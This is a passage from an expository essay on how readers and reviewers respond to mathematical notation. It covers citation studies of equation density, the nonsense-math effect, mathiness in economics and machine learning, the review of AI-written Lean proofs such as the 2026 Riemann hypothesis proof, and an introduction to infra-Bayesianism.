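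More elaborate presentation may even harm learning. Roy, Inglis and Alcock (2017), in *Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs*, gave some undergraduates a proof with spoken commentary and animations that pointed out its logical connections, and gave others the same kind of proof in ordinary text. The two groups understood it about equally well at first, but in a later test those who had watched the animated version remembered less.

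## Equations in published papers: citations and reviewers' judgments

Citations and reviewers' ratings give some evidence about how researchers, rather than students, respond to equations. Citations show which papers others used or at least mentioned, and ratings show how good a paper seems to the people who decide whether to publish it.

### Equation density in biology

In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) examined all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998. The papers had an average of 0.43 equations per page and a maximum of 7.29, counting only equations printed on separate lines. By May 2011 they had an average of about 45 citations each, excluding self-citations.

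A few papers had hundreds of citations and most had far fewer, so Fawcett and Higginson used a negative binomial regression, which is designed for such uneven counts. They allowed for each paper's journal and length. In their model, a paper's expected citations fall by 22 per cent with each additional equation per page. A paper that would otherwise get 40 citations would get about 31 with one more equation per page, and about 24 with two more.

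This figure probably exaggerates the drop for papers of normal length. The model also lets the effect of equations vary with length, and the published coefficients make sense only if 0.78 applies to a hypothetical paper of zero pages. Each page then multiplies the factor by about 1.02, so for a ten-page paper it is 0.78 × 1.02¹⁰, or about 0.95, a drop of only 5 per cent. This correction is rough because the 1.02 is uncertain, but it fits the paper's graphs, where the decline is much clearer for papers of fewer than ten pages.

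Most of the decline came from readers who were not theorists. Fawcett and Higginson classed a citing paper as theoretical if its title or abstract contained the word "model", apart from phrases such as "model organism". In a check of 200 papers, this rule was right 84.5 per cent of the time. Non-theoretical papers cited a paper 35 per cent less often for each additional equation per page in its main text, or about 20 per cent less often after the same correction for a ten-page paper. Citations from theoretical papers did not decline overall, and theoretical papers cited long papers more often when those papers had many equations.

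Equations in an appendix made no detectable difference, with a factor of 0.99. Fawcett and Higginson therefore suggested moving some equations there, and also recommended adding more explanation around the rest. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for appendix equations runs from 0.65 to 1.52. That range includes 0.72, the estimate for equations in the main text, so the data don't show that appendices are safer.

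### Whether readers need more training

Four letters to the journal disputed these conclusions. Chitnis and Smith (2012), in *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, blamed the readers. They argued that biologists need equations to state ideas precisely enough for others to build on. Their example was their own model of malaria immunity, which they had expressed entirely in analogies and never managed to describe formally, making it nearly useless for further research. They also warned that reviewers are less likely to check equations in an appendix.

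Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, also wanted biologists to learn more mathematics, and objected to treating citations as a sign of understanding. The paper that introduced BLAST, a tool for comparing genetic sequences, had 32,000 citations, yet users commonly misread the main statistic that BLAST reports. Fawcett and Higginson subtitled their 2012 reply to the letters "Communicating theory effectively requires more explanation, not fewer equations", a more moderate position than the title of their original paper suggests.

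Physicists learn much more mathematics than most biologists, so physics offers a partial test of the argument about training. In *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015) plotted citations against equations for papers from two volumes of *Physical Review Letters*, a leading journal in which nearly every paper is four pages long. They saw no reliable relationship. They also argued that the result in biology depended on how Fawcett and Higginson had grouped the papers in their graphs.

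Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, answered that they had used the groups only to draw graphs, not in the regression. They then ran a similar regression on the physics data. According to their *Statistical Analysis of the Effect of Equations on Citations* (2016), the 1,906 papers had 6 per cent fewer citations for each additional equation per page, with a confidence interval from 2 to 10 per cent. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), in *Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, maintained that the data were too noisy to reveal a clear trend and that a correlation would not show its cause.

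Higginson and Fawcett have the stronger argument about noise, since a regression can detect a weak trend that nobody would notice in a graph. But Kollmer and colleagues are right about causes. For example, Higginson and Fawcett calculated that 45 moderately cited physics papers would have gained 476 citations if their authors had halved the density of equations, which follows only if the equations themselves put readers off.

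The University of Exeter's press release, *Even physicists are "afraid" of mathematics*, goes too far in presenting the physics result as a sign that poor training is not the cause. After correction for length, the drop is about 16 per cent for a four-page biology paper, compared with 6 per cent in physics. A smaller drop among better-trained readers is what one would expect if training helped, although the two fields differ in many other ways.

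### Equations or topic

A paper with many equations usually has a different subject from a paper with none. A mathematical model of how birds choose mates and a field study of their nests have different audiences, and fewer biologists may be able to use the model in their own work, however clearly its author explains it. Topic is therefore a serious confounder, because the number of equations partly reflects how theoretical the topic is.

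In another of the letters, *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, Gibbons (2012) argued that without an independent measure of theoretical content, citation data cannot show whether biologists find equations hard to follow or are less interested in theory. Less interest in theory could be quite reasonable, since most proposed theories turn out to be wrong.

His model fitted the data better when he let the effect of equations differ between journals. In *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory, the factor for equations in the main text was 2.1, so citations rose with equation density. The size of this factor is doubtful because the model also included terms for length, but the result suggests that the decline depends on who reads the journal.

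Citation habits also vary between fields. *Citation Statistics* (2009), a report by mathematical scientists, describes low citation counts as part of the culture of mathematics. *Citations versus expert opinions* (2020) links them to mathematicians' reliance on proof, which leaves fewer reasons to cite other people's work. In a comparison that mixed mathematics with biology, papers with more equations would therefore have fewer citations, even if no reader minded equations.

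Separating the effect of notation from that of topic would require randomly assigning readers to two versions of the same paper, one with more equations and one with more words. Nobody can do this with papers from 1998. *Shedding light on the 'dark side' of phylogenetic comparative methods*, a later biology paper, cites the study as evidence that equations impede understanding, but Fawcett and Higginson did not measure understanding.

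### An equation that made no sense

Kimmo Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he tested this on 200 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. All reported having a postgraduate degree (a master's for 88 per cent) and experience of reading research.

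Each participant read two real abstracts, one about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson chose one at random and added a sentence saying that the researchers had developed a mathematical model "to describe sequential effects" and giving an equation. He had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

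Participants rated the quality of the research in each abstract from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher they rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
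| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage is statistically significant but small, about a fifth of the typical spread between participants. Participants who had read more than 100 research reports showed at least as large an effect as those who had read between 10 and 100.

The equation may not explain the whole effect. Eriksson did not test an irrelevant sentence in plain words, and the sentence he added also told readers that the researchers had built a model. Some participants may have given credit for the extra work, regardless of the symbols. Eriksson acknowledges that the difference between fields might come from something other than mathematical training. He points to a related experiment by Weisberg and colleagues in 2008, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychology more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. That result supports the general idea,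 though the experiment did not test equations. Neither experiment used reviewers working on full papers.

### Mathiness

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), the economist Paul Romer described a subtler misuse of mathematics, which he called mathiness: a mixture of words and symbols that looks like mathematical theory but only loosely connects the words to the symbols. His example is a growth model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott that includes "location" as an input to production. Location has no unit of measurement, and they assume that a country's supply of it is proportional to its population. Romer asks whether an extra 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as an extra five-year-old, which the equations don't specify.

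Romer feared that mathiness would drive out good theory, much as bad used cars can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. Readers who have wasted time on empty equations stop checking any equations, and authors then have less reason to get them right. He thought this might already have happened, because nobody had caught a simple mistake in a paper by Robert Lucas before publication. The proof needs α/γ to be less than 1, but on the same page γ = αγ/(γ + δ), with all three letters positive. Dividing by γ gives α = γ + δ, so α/γ must be greater than 1. Romer did not call this slip mathiness, since anyone can make one, but he took it as a sign that colleagues, reviewers and editors had not been reading the mathematics.

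One mistake is weak evidence about a whole profession. Romer also had a stake, because the papers he criticised opposed the kind of growth model he had helped to develop. The economics writer Noah Smith, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Noah Smith, Paul Romer, "Mathiness", and Baking the Politics into the Microfoundations…*, doubted that "location" was much worse than "human capital", a term from older theory that Romer admired and that is also hard to measure.

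Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, made the same charge about machine learning papers. Their main example is the paper that introduced Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's internal numbers to reduce its mistakes. Adam worked well in experiments. The paper also included a theorem that the method would converge if the problem was shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips to get stuck in. Training a neural network is not generally a problem of this kind, so the theorem did little to support the paper's main claims, and its proof also turned out to be wrong.

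When Lipton was a PhD student, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth. Steinhardt admits that he put a theorem of limited relevance in one of his own papers. These admissions are more persuasive than accusations would be, but they show only what authors believe about reviewers. A real theorem on a neighbouring subject is much harder to dismiss than the nonsense equation Eriksson used, so his results may not mean that machine-learning reviewers are immune, even though most have technical degrees.

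### Machine-learning reviews since 2025

Most of the recent evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, analysed 28,358 submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found that more clearly written papers were more likely to be accepted. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that a reviewer's overall rating correlates most strongly with the score for contribution, followed by soundness. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), which uses reviews from 2024 to 2026, finds that the presentation score predicts acceptance about a third as strongly as the contribution score does when the other scores are equal.

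The same reviewers gave all these scores, and a reviewer who likes a paper may rate it higher on everything. The scores also don't separate equations from the rest of the presentation.

In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained AI models to predict the conference's decision from the paper alone, without using reviewers' scores. Half of the test papers were accepted, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The best model, which was given images of the pages, was right 68 per cent of the time. Models given only the text, including the formulas, did worse, so the images probably helped because they showed figures and layout.

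The newer studies therefore neither confirm nor overturn the older findings. They suggest that clear papers do better at ICLR, which is a reason to doubt that adding hard equations helps a paper there, but a clear paper can still contain an unnecessary theorem.

### What reviewers could do

The same equations can impress one reader and deter another, or do both to the same person. A reviewer with little mathematical training can admire an equation without understanding it, but a researcher who wants to use the result has to work through it. A favourable review is therefore weak evidence that other people can use the paper, or that anyone has checked the mathematics.

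Editors could ask each reviewer to state which derivations they checked, and find another reviewer for any important one that nobody checked. This should include derivations in appendices, given Chitnis and Smith's warning. Higginson and Fawcett sensibly suggest that authors keep the equations that state a model's assumptions in the main text, with an explanation, and move only intermediate steps to the appendix.

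Conferences could also test their reviewers directly, by giving some of them a paper with an irrelevant theorem or a planted mistake and others the same paper without it. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has already run experiments on a similar scale. In 2014 and 2021 it sent some submissions to two separate committees, and according to Konan and colleagues, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

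Such a test would be more useful now that AI systems can easily produce pages of plausible equations, because equations are no longer much of a sign of an author's effort. Computers can also increasingly check the steps of a proof. That could have exposed the mistake in the Adam paper, but a reviewer would still have had to ask what the theorem added to the paper.

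## The Riemann hypothesis in Lean: review when a computer checks the steps

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. For decades, someone had to rewrite each proof by hand in the software's own language, which was slow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. Nobody can read that much code, so reviewers have to know which parts they can safely skip.

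### What the computer checks

A short theorem in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` states that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a theorem from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel accepts the theorem only if the proof establishes exactly that statement. Authors can use any software to write the proof, including an unreliable AI, because the kernel checks it.

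A reviewer who trusts the kernel can therefore ignore everything after `:=`, but still has to read the statement and the definitions of its terms. The reviewer also needs a list of the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, because an author could declare a famous conjecture to be an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. One treats statements that imply each other as equal, another does the same for objects that an author has declared equivalent, and the third picks an element from any non-empty collection.

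The kernel can have bugs too. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, mentions a bug that affected Lean's soundness, its guarantee against accepting false proofs. Programmers have therefore written independent kernels that can check the same proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. If the real part of s is greater than 1,

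ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Their position determines how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate.

Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and also some famous conjectures. It states this one under the name `RiemannHypothesis`, as a claim about every complex number s that meets three conditions:

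- `riemannZeta s = 0` means that s is a zero of the zeta function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` means that no natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1). Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so this excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without it the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not 1/2.
- `s ≠ 1` excludes the point where the zeta function has no value.

The conclusion, `s.re = 1 / 2`, is that the real part of s is 1/2. Here `1 / 2` means one half because `s.re` is a real number. With natural numbers, Lean would round the result down to 0.

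The clause about s = 1 concerns a point where the series is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. But every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's zeta function needs one at 1. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a construction in which one step subtracts 1/(1 − s). Since Lean defines 1/0 as 0, this construction happens to give a value of about −0.977 at 1.

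David Loeffler's first version of the statement did not include `s ≠ 1`, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the possible problem. If the accidental value of `riemannZeta 1` had been 0, 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would have been "trivially false". The value is about −0.977, so the condition `riemannZeta s = 0` already excludes s = 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web guide to the statement, gives a Lean proof that the extra clause makes no logical difference. The clause still helps readers, because they can trust the statement without knowing that value.

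Smaller details can matter more. The proof released in November 2026 also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. One of its statements is about zeros with `0 < s.re` and `s.re < 1`, and changing the first `<` to `≤` would make it false, because some of these functions have infinitely many zeros with real part 0.

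### When Lean proves the wrong thing

Misformalisation is writing a formal statement that a computer accepts but that doesn't mean what its author intended. For example, no number x satisfies 1/x = 0 in ordinary mathematics, but `∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0` is a theorem in Lean, because Lean defines 1/0 as 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem would mislead anyone who expected the usual meaning of division. Lean uses this convention so that authors don't have to prove that a denominator is not zero every time they divide.

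Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles without complaint:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is fairly safe, since nobody will be able to prove the statement. A mistake that makes a hard theorem easy is more dangerous, because the proof will then pass the computer's check.

A paper and its Lean code can differ even when nothing has been mistranslated. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of the 290 cases with code, or 13 per cent, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. This is a good reason to ask which results "checked in Lean" refers to, but the 13 per cent is not an error rate for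 translation into Lean, because OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results. Buzzard adds that for many of the other papers nobody had yet run all the necessary tests, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

The Lean proof can also differ from the one in the paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the two do not correspond in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The theorem can still be correct, but a reader who finds a strange step in the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

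### Errors in a 15,000-page proof

Formalisation also tests proofs that people have relied on for years. A finite simple group is a group that cannot be broken down into smaller ones, much as a prime number cannot be factored. The classification theorem lists them all as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Specialists announced in the early 1980s that it was complete, but the part about one class of groups, called quasithin, had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. Lean's kernel would not have accepted a proof with such a gap. Buzzard reports on the Xena blog that the company Axiom Math has since announced a computer-checked version.

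The theorem held up, so the specialists were right to believe it even though some of their written steps were wrong. Experts can often repair a faulty step because they understand the argument around it. But a slip as small as a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its October papers, none of which came with Lean code.

The statement Axiom proved is harder to check than the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. In November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

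That makes sense for a complete list, though it sounds circular. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and therefore impossible to prove. The argument does not work for a definition that is too broad. If one entry accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would still be true, but worthless.

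### A proof of 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the proof of abc, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, which by his account "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof was 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib. It had no accompanying paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

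Other mathematicians accepted the proof within a day. The announcement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), follows four questions that Buzzard set out eight days before the release.

He first asks whether the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Most of this checking was already done, because the statement was part of Mathlib and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before anyone had a proof to promote.

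Next, reviewers have to compile the code, which means running all of it through Lean. This now takes a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland (2026) reported a complete build without errors on the day of the release, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported file.

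Reviewers then check that the code proves the intended statement. An author can give a familiar name to a different definition, so a line that looks like Mathlib's may mean something else. The Lean community therefore wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match.

Finally, they have to make sure that no bug in the kernel let a false proof through. Several kernels checked a 62-gigabyte export of the raw proof, and checking the export could not run any malicious code hidden in the original. The kernel nanoda took 28 minutes, and con-leche took just over three. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that, if set theory is consistent, it cannot accept a false proof.

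Some runs failed at first, though none of these failures was a rejection of the proof. Older versions of two checkers declined the file because they did not support one of its constructions, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it. A third checker reached its step limit on five modules, which passed after Sutherland raised the limit.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, did a separate check. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the check, which included a scan of every source file for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. It covered all five of Alpöge's theorems, including those about Dirichlet L-functions, whereas the communities' certificate covered only the Riemann hypothesis.

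### The 76,000-line version

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. A day later Rubinstein reported that it had passed every check, including a five-hour run with six kernels. Sernau's group also released a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, so here, as with many of the notations in earlier sections, the shortest version is not the easiest to read.

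The five statements are worded identically in the old and new proofs, but the proofs use different releases of Mathlib, and the meaning of a name depends on the library that defines it. Artificial Wasteland quotes a caution from Sutherland, who found that the main definitions agreed but some lower-level ones did not, and that nobody had formally checked that the two versions were equivalent. The practical risk is small, because each proof passed its checks with its own release of Mathlib.

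### Learning why it is true

A few days after the certificate, Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should be something people can share and understand. "Empty" seems too strong, since mathematicians can now rely on the theorem in their own work. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that a certificate does not teach anyone a method to use on the next problem.

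Mathematicians began that work immediately. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and expanded it to 265 pages the next day, with help from three AI systems. The guide is meant to explain the proof in the language of classical number theory, without Lean, and it works through the simplest case in full. It is still incomplete, because it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not prove any of them outright.

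Another guide, Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into fourteen components and links each step to the Lean source. In outline, the proof has one very hard part, which puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. The limit holds throughout long intervals, such as from a million to a billion, and these intervals occur arbitrarily far along the number line. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part above 1/2, the sums would break the limit somewhere. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4 and so on, the zeros are symmetrical about the line with real part 1/2, so none of them has a real part below 1/2 either.

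Lean has also checked the later steps separately, with the limit as an assumption. A reader can therefore study how the limit implies the Riemann hypothesis without first learning the much harder mathematics behind the limit. Dividing a proof this way may help more than shortening the code, because it lets specialists share the work.

An earlier result suggests that such efforts can succeed. In October Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao says he wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing results. He thinks the most valuable part comes when a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

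### AI readers of ordinary papers

Most mathematics is still written for people, and AI systems now review some of it in that form. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Brian Conrad, one of the number theorists who had tried to follow Mochizuki's theory, had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours after posting the draft that several people had reported problems they found with the help of different AI models.

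The speed is impressive, but we can't tell from one manuscript how reliable such reviews are. A useful test would be to plant mistakes in sound papers, then count how many are caught and how many false alarms are raised. Some of the planted mistakes should be inconsistent notation, such as a letter that changes meaning halfway through. A human reader may silently correct such a slip, but it can also hide a real gap, as Scholze and Stix suspected of Mochizuki's "pilot objects".

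Authors can also translate their own work into Lean before anyone else reviews it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using AI to verify research papers in Lean and gives instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model. Translation forces an author to give every symbol one definite meaning, so it should expose inconsistent notation that a reader might miss. The author still has to check that each meaning is the intended one.

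### Where readable notation still matters

The notation inside a Lean proof no longer matters much to a reviewer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because Lean's kernel checks an ugly line as reliably as an elegant one. Several notations in earlier sections helped people avoid slips in long calculations, and that benefit matters less when a computer can catch the slips.

Readable notation matters more in statements and definitions, which a person still has to check, than in proof steps. Alpöge's proof was easy to accept because the statement is only a few lines long and uses terms that Mathlib's experts had already examined. Axiom's theorem is harder to check because it depends on 5,600 lines of definitions.

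Shared libraries need the same care, since later authors build on their definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

New theories are the hardest case. The Riemann hypothesis was more than 160 years old when Alpöge proved it, and mathematicians agreed on what it meant. A new theory has new definitions, and Mathlib has no trusted statement to compare them with. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions, but people have to decide whether the definitions describe what the author wanted to study.

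## Infra-Bayesianism: an alignment theory rewritten for its readers

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and act when none of its hypotheses about the world is exactly right. Alexander Appel, who posts under the name Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* and several technical posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. Many readers gave up on the posts, and other people have been rewriting them since. The theory therefore exists in an old notation and a new one, and the two versions also differ in other ways.

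### Why some researchers want theorems

Kosoy wants to prove that an AI system will behave well, not only test it. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, Adam Shimi (2021) sets out the assumptions behind this aim. An AI system could do harm on a scale where people fail to notice or can't respond, and some experiments might leave nobody able to try again. Researchers therefore need to explain why a system is safe, as well as show that it passes tests. Shimi thinks nearly all alignment researchers accept this much.

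They disagree about whether the explanation has to be a mathematical theory. Most would welcome such theorems, but some doubt that anyone will find them. Kosoy's programme also assumes that the best place to look for them is the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

The doubts are reasonable, because a theorem covers only the systems and environments that meet its assumptions. The convergence theorem in the Adam paper did not cover the neural networks that people were training, and a proof about an idealised agent could have the same weakness. Kosoy's best answer is that the usual assumptions are too strong and that infra-Bayesianism replaces one of the least realistic ones.

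### An agent that has left out the truth

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis on a list a probability, then raises or lowers these probabilities as evidence arrives. Learning theorists call the case where the true hypothesis is on the list, with any probability above zero, the realizable case. In this case, the agent's predictions eventually match what it observes.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first part of Brittany Gelb's 2025 introduction to the theory, describes what can happen otherwise. An agent watching a series of coin flips assumes that the coin has some fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip.

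Suppose the real sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads and so on. The first 31 flips contain 21 heads, so the agent gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3, on the next flip. The next 32 flips are all tails, which lowers the estimate to 22/65, or about 1/3. The 64 flips after that are all heads. More data never helps, because each run is twice as long as the last.

Any agent that studies the real world has this problem in some form, because the world is too complicated for any hypothesis on its list to describe exactly. The agent is also part of the world, so an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that an agent thinking about itself cannot have a perfect model of itself.

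One of Gelb's readers objected that an agent can sometimes learn a rule that it could not calculate. Suppose a hidden rule takes a network of points and gives the size of either the largest group in which every point is connected to every other, or the largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to calculate for big networks, but the agent can find out which rule it faces by asking about a network in which all n points are connected to each other. The first rule gives n and the second gives 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a learnable list of hypotheses that included an exact description of the universe. That seems right, although the objection shows that hard calculations are not the whole problem.

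Infra-Bayesianism lets the agent use incomplete hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy give the example "every other bit is a 0", which leaves the remaining bits unspecified. Such a hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the description.

### Rain and the worst case

Suppose someone knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. The set of all distributions in this range is a credal set, which means that it includes its end points and every mixture of its members. The person has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and values the possible results on a scale from 0 to 1:

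| | Rain | Dry | Worst expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

With the umbrella, the worst case is a 0.2 chance of rain, which gives an expectation of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56. Without it, the worst case is a 0.6 chance of rain, which gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The rule is to choose the act with the highest worst-case expectation, so the person takes the umbrella. A Bayesian who settled on a 0.3 chance of rain would leave it at home, because the expectation is 0.7 without it and 0.59 with it.

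In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy compares the rule to playing against an adversary who picks the distribution. The 2020 posts call this adversary Murphy. The rule guarantees an expected result of at least 0.56 as long as the real chance of rain is somewhere in the range. But the person carries an umbrella on many days when leaving it behind would have been better.

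Pessimism is more useful against a better-informed opponent. In an example from Gelb, Bob thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely answers to each of two questions. He can bet on whichever question Omega asks him, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Omega knows the answers and can predict Bob's bets, so if he would get either question wrong, it asks him that one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his average loss per round is 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10, or about 48 cents. An infra-Bayesian agent whose credal set allows for such an opponent refuses to bet.

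### The number b

A credal set is enough for a single decision. To handle an agent that learns something and then has to decide again, Appel and Kosoy replace each distribution with a pair (m, b). The measure m gives weights to outcomes, as a distribution does, but the weights need not add up to 1. The offset b is the value the agent expected from possibilities it has now ruled out.

At the two ends of the range, the weights for rain and dry weather are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), and b is 0. Suppose the person plans to take the umbrella, and then it rains. The update removes dry weather from each measure and moves its weighted value into b. Taking the umbrella in dry weather has value 0.5, so a weight of 0.8 becomes b = 0.4, and a weight of 0.4 becomes b = 0.2. The pairs of rain weight and b are now (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2). If v is the value of an act in the rain, the act's worst case is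 the smaller of 0.2v + 0.4 and 0.6v + 0.2. For the umbrella, v is 0.8, so the worst case is 0.56, as before.

The full rule also subtracts a constant from every b and rescales, so that the worst and best possible acts again count as 0 and 1. The pairs become (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0). The ranking of acts stays the same, but a weight of 1.5 can't be a probability, so the theory needs measures.

The offset does not affect the decision here, because an act that is better in the rain is better under both pairs. It does in Appel and Kosoy's own example. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but when the coin lands heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments.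 Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is best in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS, so only the response to heads is in question:

| Plan if the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails". If the coin then lands heads, and the agent updates each environment separately and forgets the rest, it will earn 1 or 0 whichever it says. Both choices have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. The offset records that the other side of the coin was worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts restores the numbers in the table, and the agent says "tails". Its choice after updating matches its plan, which decision theorists call dynamic consistency.

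To use the rule, the agent has to know how well it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. Shimi points out that the theory does not explain how to calculate this.

### One definition in two versions

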